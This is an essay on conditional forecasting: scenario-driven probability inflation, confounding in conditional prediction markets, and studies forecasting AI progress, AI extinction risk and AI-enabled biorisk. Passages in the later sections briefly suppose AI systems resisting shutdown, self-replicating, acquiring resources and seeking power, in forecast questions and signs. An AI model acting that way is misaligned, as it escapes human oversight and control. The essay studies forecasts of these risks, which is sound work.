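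A reader might give "a blockade of Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips and AI progress stalls by 2030" a higher probability than another reader gives "AI progress stalls by 2030".

Philip Tetlock found a related effect among political experts, according to Econlib's (2006) summary of his book on expert judgement. He had them imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Beforehand, their probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to roughly 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158 percent. The exercise also made them less accurate by raising their probabilities for things that didn't happen. Open-minded specialists, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were affected most, because they could find something plausible in every story.

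Dividing every probability by 1.58 would restore the total to 100 percent and turn a 40 percent chance of some outcome into 25 percent. But if the probabilities of the most vivid futures were inflated the most, they would still be too high after the division.

Imagining detailed scenarios can raise or lower a chain's final probability, depending on which outcome the scenarios lead to. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe in some detail how regulation, war, disease, depression and warnings from AI itself could each stop progress, so their combined 62 percent chance of derailment may be inflated in the same way as Tetlock's totals. They come close to acknowledging this problem in an appendix on choosing a starting probability. They list 20 futures without transformative AGI and 2 with it, which gives a "neutral" starting guess of 9 percent. They concede that the same method would have given 91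 percent if they had listed 20 futures with it and 2 without.

### A procedure, and an answer for the restated claim

Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose joining scenarios to probability judgements instead of choosing between them. Scenarios suggest possibilities that a forecaster might have missed, and probabilities that have to add up limit how far any story can run away with the forecast. One way to combine them is the following:

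1. Write down a probability for the plain outcome before thinking through any story.
2. Divide the future into a few cases that can't overlap and that leave nothing out. Make their probabilities add up to 100 percent before going further.
3. For a chain of steps, suppose that the earlier steps have succeeded, ask what would best explain that success, and only then estimate the next one. Merge steps that would share an explanation.
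4. Estimate the chance of the outcome in the cases where the expected route fails, and add it in.
5. Count futures instead of juggling percentages. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made the conjunction error much less often when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description.
6. Compare the result with the first guess. If they differ, change the number with the weakest support, not whichever one closes the gap.

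If AI has progressed rapidly, the claim restated earlier gives a 60 percent chance that Americans will use generative AI in at least 25 percent of their work hours in early 2032. The economists' unconditional medians suggest a share of about 13 percent by then, so a reader might start with a 10 percent chance of the share reaching 25 percent.

Straight lines between the economists' 2030 and 2050 medians put the share in early 2032 at about 16 percent after moderate progress and 10 percent after slow progress. The reader might therefore guess a 20 percent chance of reaching 25 after moderate progress and a 5 percent chance after slow progress. With the economists' probabilities for the three scenarios, 1,000 futures divide up like this:

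| AI progress by the end of 2030 | Futures | Share of work hours reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 140 | 84 |
| Moderate | 474 | 95 |
| Slow | 386 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 198 |

The unconditional forecast is about 20 percent, a third of the conditional one and twice the first guess. More than half of it comes from futures without rapid progress, which the restated claim doesn't cover. The 20 percent guess for moderate progress has the weakest support, because the economists gave only medians for that scenario. Halving that guess would lower the total to 15 percent, while doubling the chance of rapid progress would raise it to 26 percent. Studying how offices adopt moderately better AI would therefore help a reader improve this forecast about as much as another argument about how fast AI will improve.

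## Why a conditional probability is not the effect of an action

A reader who learns at the end of 2030 that AI progress was rapid can use the table of 1,000 futures to forecast how much Americans will use AI at work. But a government that wants more people to use AI can't use the table to predict the effect of speeding up progress, because futures with rapid progress may differ from the rest in many ways that extra research funding would not bring about. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* distinguishes what happens "in worlds where thing happens" from what happens "if I make thing happen".

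An action can even be associated with more of an outcome that it reduces. Fires with many fire engines present do more damage than fires with only one, because fire services send more engines to bigger fires, but sending fewer engines would increase the damage.

### A pause that halves the risk

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a serious warning incident, in which an AI system does real damage before its developers regain control. Governments then pause AI development in 80 percent of the futures with an incident and in 10 percent of those without one. If they don't pause, the chance of a later disaster is 30 percent after an incident, since the incident is a sign that something is badly wrong, and 5 percent otherwise. A pause halves the risk in both cases. In 1,000 futures, that gives:

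| | Futures | Disasters | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, pause | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| Incident, no pause | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| No incident, pause | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| No incident, no pause | 720 | 36 | 5% |

Governments pause in 240 futures, and 26 of those end in disaster, so P(disaster | pause) is 10.8 percent. They don't pause in the other 760, and 48 of those end in disaster, so P(disaster | no pause) is 6.3 percent. Someone who opposes pauses could quote both figures accurately and still be wrong about how a pause affects the risk of disaster.

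Two thirds of the futures with a pause also had an incident, compared with about 5 percent of the futures without a pause. The incident is a *confounder*, which means it makes both the condition and the consequence more likely, so they occur together even if one doesn't cause the other. Here it hides a large benefit. The pause halves the risk, but it would have to remove about 71 percent of the risk before the futures with a pause looked as safe as the others.

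To find the effect of a pause, imagine that governments pause in all 1,000 futures, whether or not there has been an incident. There would be 30 disasters in the 200 futures with an incident and 20 in the other 800, for a risk of 5 percent. If governments never paused, there would be 60 and 40, for a risk of 10 percent. Statisticians write the risk under a forced pause as P(disaster | do(pause)), to distinguish making the condition true from learning that it is true. With A for the pause, B for the disaster and C for the incident, the two formulas are

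P(B|A) = P(C|A)·P(B|A and C) + P(not C|A)·P(B|A and not C)

P(B|do(A)) = P(C)·P(B|A and C) + P(not C)·P(B|A and not C).

The two formulas differ only in how much weight they give to an incident. The upper one uses the chance of an incident given a pause, which is two thirds. The lower one uses the overall chance of an incident, 20 percent, because forcing a pause doesn't change whether there was an incident beforehand. The lower formula is correct only if C is the only confounder. If governments also tend to pause when they distrust the companies, and distrust them for good reason, the calculation has to include that too.

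The figures of 10.8 and 5 percent are correct answers to different questions. An insurer who hears only that governments have paused should raise its estimate of disaster from 7.4 percent, the average over all 1,000 futures, to 10.8 percent, because a pause suggests that something has gone wrong. A minister who must choose a policy before knowing whether there will be an incident should compare a 5 percent risk if governments pause with a 10 percent risk if they don't. A minister who knows that there has been an incident should compare 15 percent with 30 percent.

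### Bets on a condition

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels all trades and returns the money if the condition fails, as in de Finetti's called-off bet. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea of using such prices to advise decision makers to his 1999 article. He calls it "futarchy" when governments do it.

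If traders knew all the probabilities in the pause example, but not whether there would be an incident, a contract on disaster would sell for 10.8 cents in a market conditional on a pause and 6.3 cents in one conditional on no pause. A trader who knew that a forced pause would lower the risk to 5 percent, and therefore sold the 10.8-cent contract for 5 cents, would lose almost 6 cents on average whenever governments paused. Traders can therefore understand the causes and still have no reason to correct the price. A government that mistook the two prices for the effects of its choices would reject a pause that would halve the risk.

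In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this argument with a live market on the war in Ukraine, where traders bet internet points instead of money. Their prices implied an 18 percent chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone, and 5.4 percent if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation for the gap, that NATO and Russian planes would clash, is probably right. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might take other risks, like sending in tanks.

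The outcome can also cause the condition. In another of Dynomight's examples, a climate treaty has no effect on emissions, but voters demand it once rising emissions have produced frightening weather. The treaty would then be a sign of high emissions. An organiser can rule this out by setting the date of the condition well before the date of the outcome. However, this does not remove confounders, which are present in the pause example even though the pause always comes before the disaster.

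*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, describes a case in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and the United States is attacked in two of them, whichever of two candidates voters elect. But a foreign dictator's survival affects both the election and the risk of attack. The chance of an attack is one in three among the states where one candidate wins, and one in four among those where the other wins. Traders would price the contracts to match these probabilities, even if they all knew that the choice of president was irrelevant to the risk.

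### Two coins

The problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, so that no outside event can influence the choice. Dynomight devised a thought experiment to show this. Each of two markets sells contracts on a different coin. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads. Anyone who bought contracts on the other coin gets their money back.

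Coin A has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and there is a 59 percent chance that the result is heads. Someone who wants heads and knows nothing more should flip coin A. But 24 hours before the markets close, the organiser will reveal which result coin B gives. If it always lands heads, its price will rise to almost $1, the organiser will flip it, and its buyers will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A instead, and coin B's buyers will get a refund. Those buyers can hardly lose, so before the reveal coin B is worth buying at almost any price below $1.

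Bolton Bailey tested this with a real market. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes, everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads, yet traders priced coin B far above it. But the prices were right by the close, because everyone had learned what coin B was, so an organiser who looked only at closing prices would have chosen correctly.

Dynomight then proposed rules under which the distortion could last until the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the markets close at once. On a 2, the organiser reveals coin B. On any other number, nothing happens. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so if V is the value of a coin B contract,

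V = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × V),

and V is about 74 cents. The first half of the sum covers an early close, when the organiser flips coin B because it costs more. In the second half, the reveal comes first, and buyers either win $1 or get back the V they paid. Whenever the markets close early, the organiser therefore flips the worse coin. With odds of 59 and 60 percent this hardly matters, but by the same formula a trick coin with only a 45 percent chance of being the heads kind would still sell for 62 cents and beat coin A.

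### Hanson's replies

Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased under both sets of rules. He says the bias arises because traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody uses that information to decide. He proposes that organisers announce when a decision is about to be made, and let people who know what the decision maker knows trade in the market. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

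This works in the pause example. If the market opens after everyone knows about the incident, the contracts will sell for 15 cents with a pause and 30 cents without one, and the difference is the effect of the pause. It is harder if the incident is secret, because officials or company staff would have to trade on what they know until the price reflected it, and many of them would be breaking the law or their employment contracts.

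In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson shows how a decision maker's private knowledge can mislead traders about whether to fire a chief executive. In a simplified version, the company is in one of two equally likely situations, and only the board knows which. In the first, a share would be worth $140 if the board kept the chief executive and $120 if it fired them, so the board keeps them. In the second, the values are $60 and $100, so the board fires them. Firing is better on average, with a share worth $110 rather than $100. But traders will pay $140 for a share on condition that the chief executive stays, and only $100 on condition that they go.

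Hanson drew up many versions of his example and concluded that the bias is rarely large enough to reverse the advice. That may be true of ordinary business decisions, but it is less reassuring for AI policy, because governments seldom take drastic steps such as a pause unless they have had bad news. Forecasts conditional on the most important policies are therefore the most likely to be confounded.

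Hanson's *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* makes a more ambitious defence. It argues that traders with the same information and the same theory of decision as the decision maker would estimate the same probabilities, so prices would give the decision maker whichever kind of probability they need. But a contract pays according to what happens in futures where the condition holds, so a trader who prices it by the effect of the action will lose money to one who prices it by the conditional probability, whatever theory either of them holds. Hanson's better point is that if someone first collects all the relevant information and then decides by a fixed rule, the decision is not evidence of anything beyond that information. The conditional probability and the effect are then equal for anyone who has the same information, which is why it helps to let insiders trade.

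### Deciding by lot

Dynomight's remedy works even when some people know more than others. Before trading starts, the decision maker promises to roll a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker can choose freely, using the market prices if they like. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision maker follows a coin flip. Traders can win or lose money only when the decision is random, so they have to estimate what each choice would cause. In the pause example, an incident would be equally common after heads and after tails, and the contracts would sell for 5 and 10 cents. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason.

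On average, the promise adds little risk. A coin flip between a 5 and a 10 percent risk of disaster gives 7.5 percent, which is 2.5 points worse than pausing. The coin decides only one time in 20, so the promise adds an eighth of a percentage point to the risk, or one extra disaster for every 800 such decisions. The greater difficulty is keeping the promise. After a frightening incident, a government that rolled a 20 and flipped tails would have to let AI development continue. If traders expect it to break its word, a pause is again a sign of an incident, and the prices are biased as before.

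Hanson also considers random decisions effective but damaging, and suggests a less damaging version in which a government randomly rejects about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. He says this would give good estimates of what happens without a change, but estimates of what happens with one could still be biased. Rejecting a good change usually does less harm than adopting a bad one, but this assumes that the status quo is fairly safe, which people dispute about AI. Someone who fears a disaster would see randomly rejecting a pause that the government had approved as the more harmful mistake.

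*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes making random decisions much rarer, at one in 1,000. Professional traders won't spend an hour on a market with a 0.1 percent chance of paying out a share of $10,000. The organiser would therefore offer $10 million, paid only if the bets stand, which an insurer could cover for slightly more than $10,000. Commenters objected that traders' money would sit idle while they waited for a refund, and that manipulators could move prices at little risk. A defender answered that the larger sums would attract enough honest traders to correct the prices.

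Another objection is that the scheme works only if the decision-makers agree to choose at random. This seems decisive for much of AI policy. One critic imagined worrying about a lawsuit from Apple and wanting to know who would win, but nobody can make Apple decide at random whether to sue. Similarly, the people running an American market can't make China's government choose its AI policy at random.

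Computer scientists ran into a related problem when they tried to pay experts for honest advice. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues point out that a decision maker can check only the forecast for the action they choose, because nobody sees what the others would have led to. Experts can therefore gain by steering the choice towards some actions. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), experts don't always have a reason to be honest if the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast. Choosing partly at random can restore that reason, even if the promising actions are still by far the most likely to be chosen. Payments then have to be larger when an unlikely action is chosen. In one of Dynomight's examples, the organiser acts on low-priced options only one time in ten but makes those bets ten times as large, so that an honest forecast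 pays equally well on average in both cases.

Forecasters can also estimate effects directly and compare their estimates with experimental results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that researchers wrote before running their studies. The models predicted the size of the effects with small errors across 3,068 results from 39 papers. This approach avoids confounding because the models are asked for the effect itself. But there are no past experiments on pausing AI worldwide, so nobody can check whether a model that accurately forecasts the effects of job-training programmes would do the same for a pause.

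### What else differs when progress is rapid

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of 3.3 percent up to 2030 if AI progress is rapid and 2.0 percent if it is slow. The 1.3-point difference isn't necessarily the effect of AI, because the two kinds of future would differ in more than AI. Karger and colleagues say that the gap in jobs in the same survey isn't "a cleanly identified causal effect" of AI's capabilities, and the same is true of the gap in growth.

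A financial crisis, for example, would both cut off money for AI and shrink the economy. Suppose a crisis takes 1.5 points off average growth and happens in 30 percent of the futures with slow AI progress but only 5 percent of those with rapid progress. The crisis then accounts for about 0.4 points of the 1.3-point gap, leaving 0.9 for AI and everything else. Other confounders would make the gap understate what AI contributes. An arms race, for instance, might speed up AI while disrupting trade.

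Karger and colleagues also asked respondents what effect each of six policies would have on growth and labour force participation. They told respondents to consider each policy in isolation, ignoring the political conditions that might lead to it. This instruction matters because many respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make new policies more likely, especially a universal basic income. The survey's version would pay every American adult $1,000 a month, and the median economist expected it to have no effect on growth.

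Yet growth could easily be higher in futures with a basic income. Suppose Congress adopts a basic income in 30 percent of the futures with rapid AI progress and 3 percent of the rest. With the economists' 14 percent chance of rapid progress, 62 percent of the futures with a basic income would then have rapid progress, compared with about 10 percent of those without. Under the economists' growth forecasts, average growth would be 2.9 percent with a basic income and 2.4 percent without. A campaigner could present the extra half a percentage point as a benefit of the policy, although the calculation assumes that the policy has no effect on growth.

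### Questions to ask before treating an "if" as a lever

- **Who could make the condition true?** A government can pause AI development within its borders, but no single actor decides whether AI progress worldwide is rapid. A forecast that depends on worldwide progress may help people prepare without telling anyone what to change.
- **How would the condition come about?** A treaty, a shortage of chips and a financial crash could all slow AI equally, but they would have very different effects on growth and safety. If the forecaster had a crash in mind, the number is a poor guide to a treaty.
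- **What else would you believe if you heard that the condition had been met?** News of a pause suggests an incident, and news of rapid progress suggests that investors kept paying. Anything on this list that also affects the consequence is a confounder.
- **Could the consequence, or the fear of it, produce the condition?** Countries that expect large job losses may be the first to pass laws about AI and jobs, so heavy losses after such a law are weak evidence against it.
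- **Does the person who has to act already know about the confounder?** If so, they should compare only futures that match what they know, as the minister did after an incident. If not, they should weight each case by its overall probability, as in the formula for do(A).
- **Would the forecast be the same if a coin flip had decided the condition?** Forecasters who would change their number have been describing the kind of world in which the condition tends to hold, and should give a separate estimate of what the action would do.

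## Testing a claim whose condition fails, is already met or lies decades away

A forecaster can fix every measure and date in a conditional forecast, separate correlation from causation, and still never find out whether the forecast was any good. The restated claim gives a 60 percent chance that, after rapid AI progress, Americans will use generative AI in at least a quarter of their work hours. But progress is rapid in only 140 of the 1,000 futures worked out earlier, so the claim can't be tested in the other 860.

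### How a conditional avoids being wrong

If the condition fails, the forecast is void, so an author can exaggerate with little expected penalty when the condition is unlikely to hold. Suppose an author believes an outcome has a 30 percent chance if the condition holds, but publishes 60 percent because it attracts more attention. A common scoring rule penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Under that rule, the exaggeration adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the average penalty the author should expect if the condition holds. If the condition has only a 14 percent chance of holding, the expected increase falls to about 0.013. Authors who write mainly about unlikely futures can exaggerate for years before anyone notices.

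Forecasters can limit this problem by covering every case. Barring a tie, exactly one of Karger and colleagues' three scenarios will win the panel's vote in 2030, so someone who gives a forecast for each scenario will get a result for one of them. It also helps to say how likely the condition is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and the consequence a 60 percent chance if that happens, has also forecast an 8.4 percent chance of both, which can be tested even if rapid progress doesn't happen.

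A condition can also be only partly met. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) brought together people who were very worried about AI and people who were not. One question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", such as hacking on its own initiative. If a company stopped one misbehaving copy of a model but kept selling access to the rest, the two groups could disagree about whether the condition had been met, with those who expect AI to be dangerous saying it had.

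The same ambiguity affects forecasts before anything has happened. If forecasters have to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture an AI that defies powerful governments, while an unworried one may picture a minor incident that only technically fits the wording. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two could appear to disagree about the consequences even if they would react the same way to the same event.

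Someone who says that AI will become pervasive if it keeps improving, but doesn't say when, can answer every disappointing year with "not yet". If the claim has a date, each such year is evidence against it. For example, a forecaster might give AI an 80 percent chance of becoming pervasive within ten years if it keeps improving, spread evenly over the decade. After five years of improvement without that result, half of the 80 percent has been ruled out, and the chance for the remaining five years is 40/60, or 67 percent. After eight such years, the chance for the remaining two is 16/36, or 44 percent.

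### Popper's criterion

The conditional form doesn't cause these problems. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) counts a statement as scientific only if it could conflict with some conceivable observation, and many conditionals pass that test easily. His main example, Einstein's theory of gravitation, implied that if starlight passes close to the sun, the star will appear slightly out of place. Stars near the sun are normally invisible, but astronomers photographed them during an eclipse and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at night. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper admired the prediction's risk because people who didn't know the theory would have expected a different result.

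Astrologers avoided this risk by making predictions so vague that they could hardly fail, which Popper calls "a typical soothsayer's trick". He says some of Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out false, but Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. A forecaster could rescue the claim "if AI keeps improving, many people will use it" in the same way. If better models appear and few people use them, the forecaster can say that AI hasn't "really" improved, because real improvement would have attracted users. Wide use is then part of the definition of improvement, so no observation can count against the claim. Popper's remedy is to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

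Even a well-written AI forecast is harder to test than Einstein's, because astronomers can repeat his test at another eclipse but the years to 2030 will happen only once. A single result also can't refute a forecast of 60 percent, so the test has to cover a forecaster's whole record. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events an 80 percent chance, the chance that eight or fewer happen is about one in 10,000, so a record that poor would discredit the forecaster. But if each forecast depends on a condition with a 14 percent chance of being met, the forecaster has to make about 143 forecasts, on average, to get 20 results.

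Smaller conditionals are easier to test. "If a firm gives its programmers a better model, they will finish more work" has a condition that experimenters can create as often as they like. A few dozen such experiments could show that one step in the argument for transformative AI is wrong, though they would not prove that AI will transform the economy.

Popper thought untestable ideas could have value, because he believed nearly all scientific theories began as myths that people later made testable. A vague story about the future of AI can be useful in the same way if somebody draws a testable claim from it.

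### A condition met years early

Sometimes the condition comes true long before forecasters expect it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

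Most respondents thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, months after the survey. Anyone who had treated the 1.5 percent as a forecast for the next decade now had to decide whether it already applied.

The figures also put a limit on how likely the experts could consistently have thought the condition was. Let A be AI matching the team by early 2026, the date in the question, and B be the epidemic in 2028. By the law of total probability, P(B) is at least P(A)·P(B|A), so

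P(A) ≤ P(B) / P(B|A) = 0.003 / 0.015 = 0.2.

This limit holds only if the 0.3 percent is an unconditional forecast that already includes the chance of A. The Forecasting Research Institute usually calls it a "baseline", which could instead mean the risk if AI stayed as it was. But a chart caption in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, its short summary of the study, describes the forecast as made "unconditionally", so the limit probably applies. For the group, the limit is only approximate, because both figures are medians and may come from different experts.

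Twenty percent is also a generous limit, since it assumes there would be no risk at all if AI fell short. If the risk in that case were 0.2 percent, an expert with these forecasts would be giving A a chance of only

(0.003 − 0.002) / (0.015 − 0.002) = 0.077,

or about 8 percent.

An expert who held both median forecasts and then learned only that the condition had been met should have raised the forecast for 2028 from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. The original figure would have been five times too low because the expert had misjudged AI, even if they had made no mistake about epidemics.

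In practice the expert would also learn other things, including what governments and companies had done in response. In another of the study's scenarios, where AI has given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. The median estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. A reader who applies the 1.5 percent today should check which safeguards are in place. The experts said in advance how much difference these safeguards would make, so citing them is not the kind of evasion Popper criticised.

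Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens would hardly help distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3 percent from one of 1.5 percent. A year without an epidemic is 99.7 percent likely at the lower risk and 98.5 percent likely at the higher. Even a century without such an epidemic would favour the lower figure by only about 3.4 to 1, if the yearly risk stayed constant. Researchers instead have to test the steps that are supposed to lead to the outcome.

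### What a randomised trial changed

One such step is that language models help beginners with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of summer 2025. The novices had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

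| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about the same size, there were five successes without the models and four with them. The typical forecast of 27 percent was clearly wrong. A smaller benefit is still possible, because a true success rate of 10 percent would produce four or fewer successes in a group of that size about one time in ten.

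Before learning the result, these 77 people put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. That matches the first study's unconditional forecast, although AI had months earlier met the condition under which that study's forecast was 1.5 percent. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because they had different respondents and the second also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should raise the forecast if anything. Some respondents may also have been counting on safeguards. Still, if the 1.5 percent had been a good guide to what informed people would believe once AI passed the test, the later forecast should have been higher. Perhaps a high test score seemed more alarming while it was hypothetical.

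Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Seeing one another's forecasts may also have influenced them. A small revision was reasonable in any case, because the trial measured what models could do for novices in mid-2025, while the outbreak question was about 2028, when people will have much better models.

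Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would pass the test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Both errors matter when a forecast uses a test score as its condition. If the score is only a stand-in for practical ability, the condition can be met before what worried the forecaster has happened.

Parry and colleagues also collected forecasts for a repeat of the trial, and these make a better conditional claim than the original. If 25 percent of novices succeed with newer models and 5 percent without, the median respondent would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7 percent. An experimenter can find out within months whether that condition holds. Respondents didn't expect it to hold soon. Their median forecast for the success rate of the group with language models was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

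### Nearer signs of a distant outcome

Most of today's forecasters won't live to see whether a forecast for 2100 was right, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore look for earlier events that would change the distant forecast. An expert first estimates the chance of the outcome, then names an event that might happen by, say, 2030 and would change that estimate considerably. The expert then gives a new estimate, assuming the event happens, and looks for a further event by 2050. A diagram of these events and estimates is called a *conditional tree*.

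Suppose a forecaster gives some disaster (B) a 1 percent chance by 2100. A particular sign has a 10 percent chance of appearing by 2030, and if it appears, the forecaster would raise the chance of disaster to 5 percent. The other conditional forecast follows from these figures:

P(B | no sign) = (P(B) − P(sign)·P(B | sign)) / P(no sign)
= (0.01 − 0.1 × 0.05) / 0.9
= 0.0056.

In 2030 the forecaster will therefore either raise the forecast from 1 percent to 5 percent or cut it to 0.56 percent. Raising it if the sign appeared but leaving it at 1 percent otherwise would be a mistake, because if the sign is evidence for the outcome, its absence must be at least slight evidence against it.

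McCaslin and colleagues rank signs by their *value of information*. This is the average improvement in a forecaster's score on the distant question from learning whether the sign has appeared. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a sign S,

value = P(S)·D(P(B|S), P(B)) + P(not S)·D(P(B|not S), P(B)),

where D(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is the average gain from forecasting q instead of p when q is the right probability. Dividing the value by what a perfect oracle would be worth, one who simply revealed whether B will happen, gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the sign would remove on average. The table compares the sign in the example with two others for the same 1 percent forecast.

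| Chance of the sign | Chance of disaster if it appears | If it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A useful sign has to be reasonably likely to appear and has to make a difference to the forecast if it does. The second sign is far more alarming than the first, but it will almost certainly not appear, and its absence would barely change the forecast. The third could easily appear, but it would hardly change the forecast.

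### Were the experts' questions better?

McCaslin and colleagues studied a distant question: whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, then turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their forecast of extinction.

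The researchers compared 13 of these questions with 10 popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

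The highest-scoring question from the interviews, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively, would remove an average of 6.3 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty about 2100, compared with 0.28 percent for the best question from the websites. Even the best interview question would therefore leave nearly all of that uncertainty.

Only eight people estimated the values, so one or two unusual forecasters could change the ranking. They were also relatively sceptical of AI risk, and a more worried group might prefer different questions. Some of the forecasts took no more than a minute. The comparison questions were also easy to beat, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to find signs of extinction, while the interviewees had been offered $1,000 if they produced one of the most valuable questions.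 The result is good evidence that asking experts for signs works better than using popular questions, but weak evidence for the precise figure of nine.

A larger problem is that the value of information measures how forecasters expect to change their minds, and they may not change them that way. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. We can also learn from events whether a forecaster judged the chance of a sign well without learning whether the forecaster was right about what the sign means for 2100. In the worked example, the sign's appearance would favour a forecaster who had given it a 40 percent chance over one who had given it 10 percent, but it would not test the 5 percent.

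Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative signs, and the extinction question conditional on each sign. More participants would make the values depend less on a few people, although those who choose to answer may be unusual too.

### What would change each side's mind

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same measure to study a disagreement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

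The table shows some of the signs they considered, all for 2030, with each group's median forecasts. Before the discussions, the median forecast of catastrophe was 25 percent in the concerned group and 0.10 percent among the sceptics.

| Sign | Concerned: chance of sign | Concerned: risk if it occurs | Sceptics: chance of sign | Sceptics: risk if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
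| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

Each group's most useful sign, measured by value of information, was that people like themselves had changed their minds. The sceptics would pay attention to other superforecasters, and the concerned group to AI safety researchers. This is reasonable if only strong new evidence would change those people's minds. But it doesn't identify the evidence, and nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for their colleagues to do so first. Apart from their peers' opinions, the concerned group cared most about whether researchers could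 make AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about whether AI sought power or whether technologies that could kill everyone arrived.

The METR sign would narrow the gap between the two groups the most, but only by about 5 percent on average. The researchers illustrate this with a pair they call Blake, a sceptic at 0.2 percent, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9 percent. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake would barely move, so they would disagree more. If it doesn't, Yael would go down to 19.4 percent. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the second case, which both of them consider more likely.

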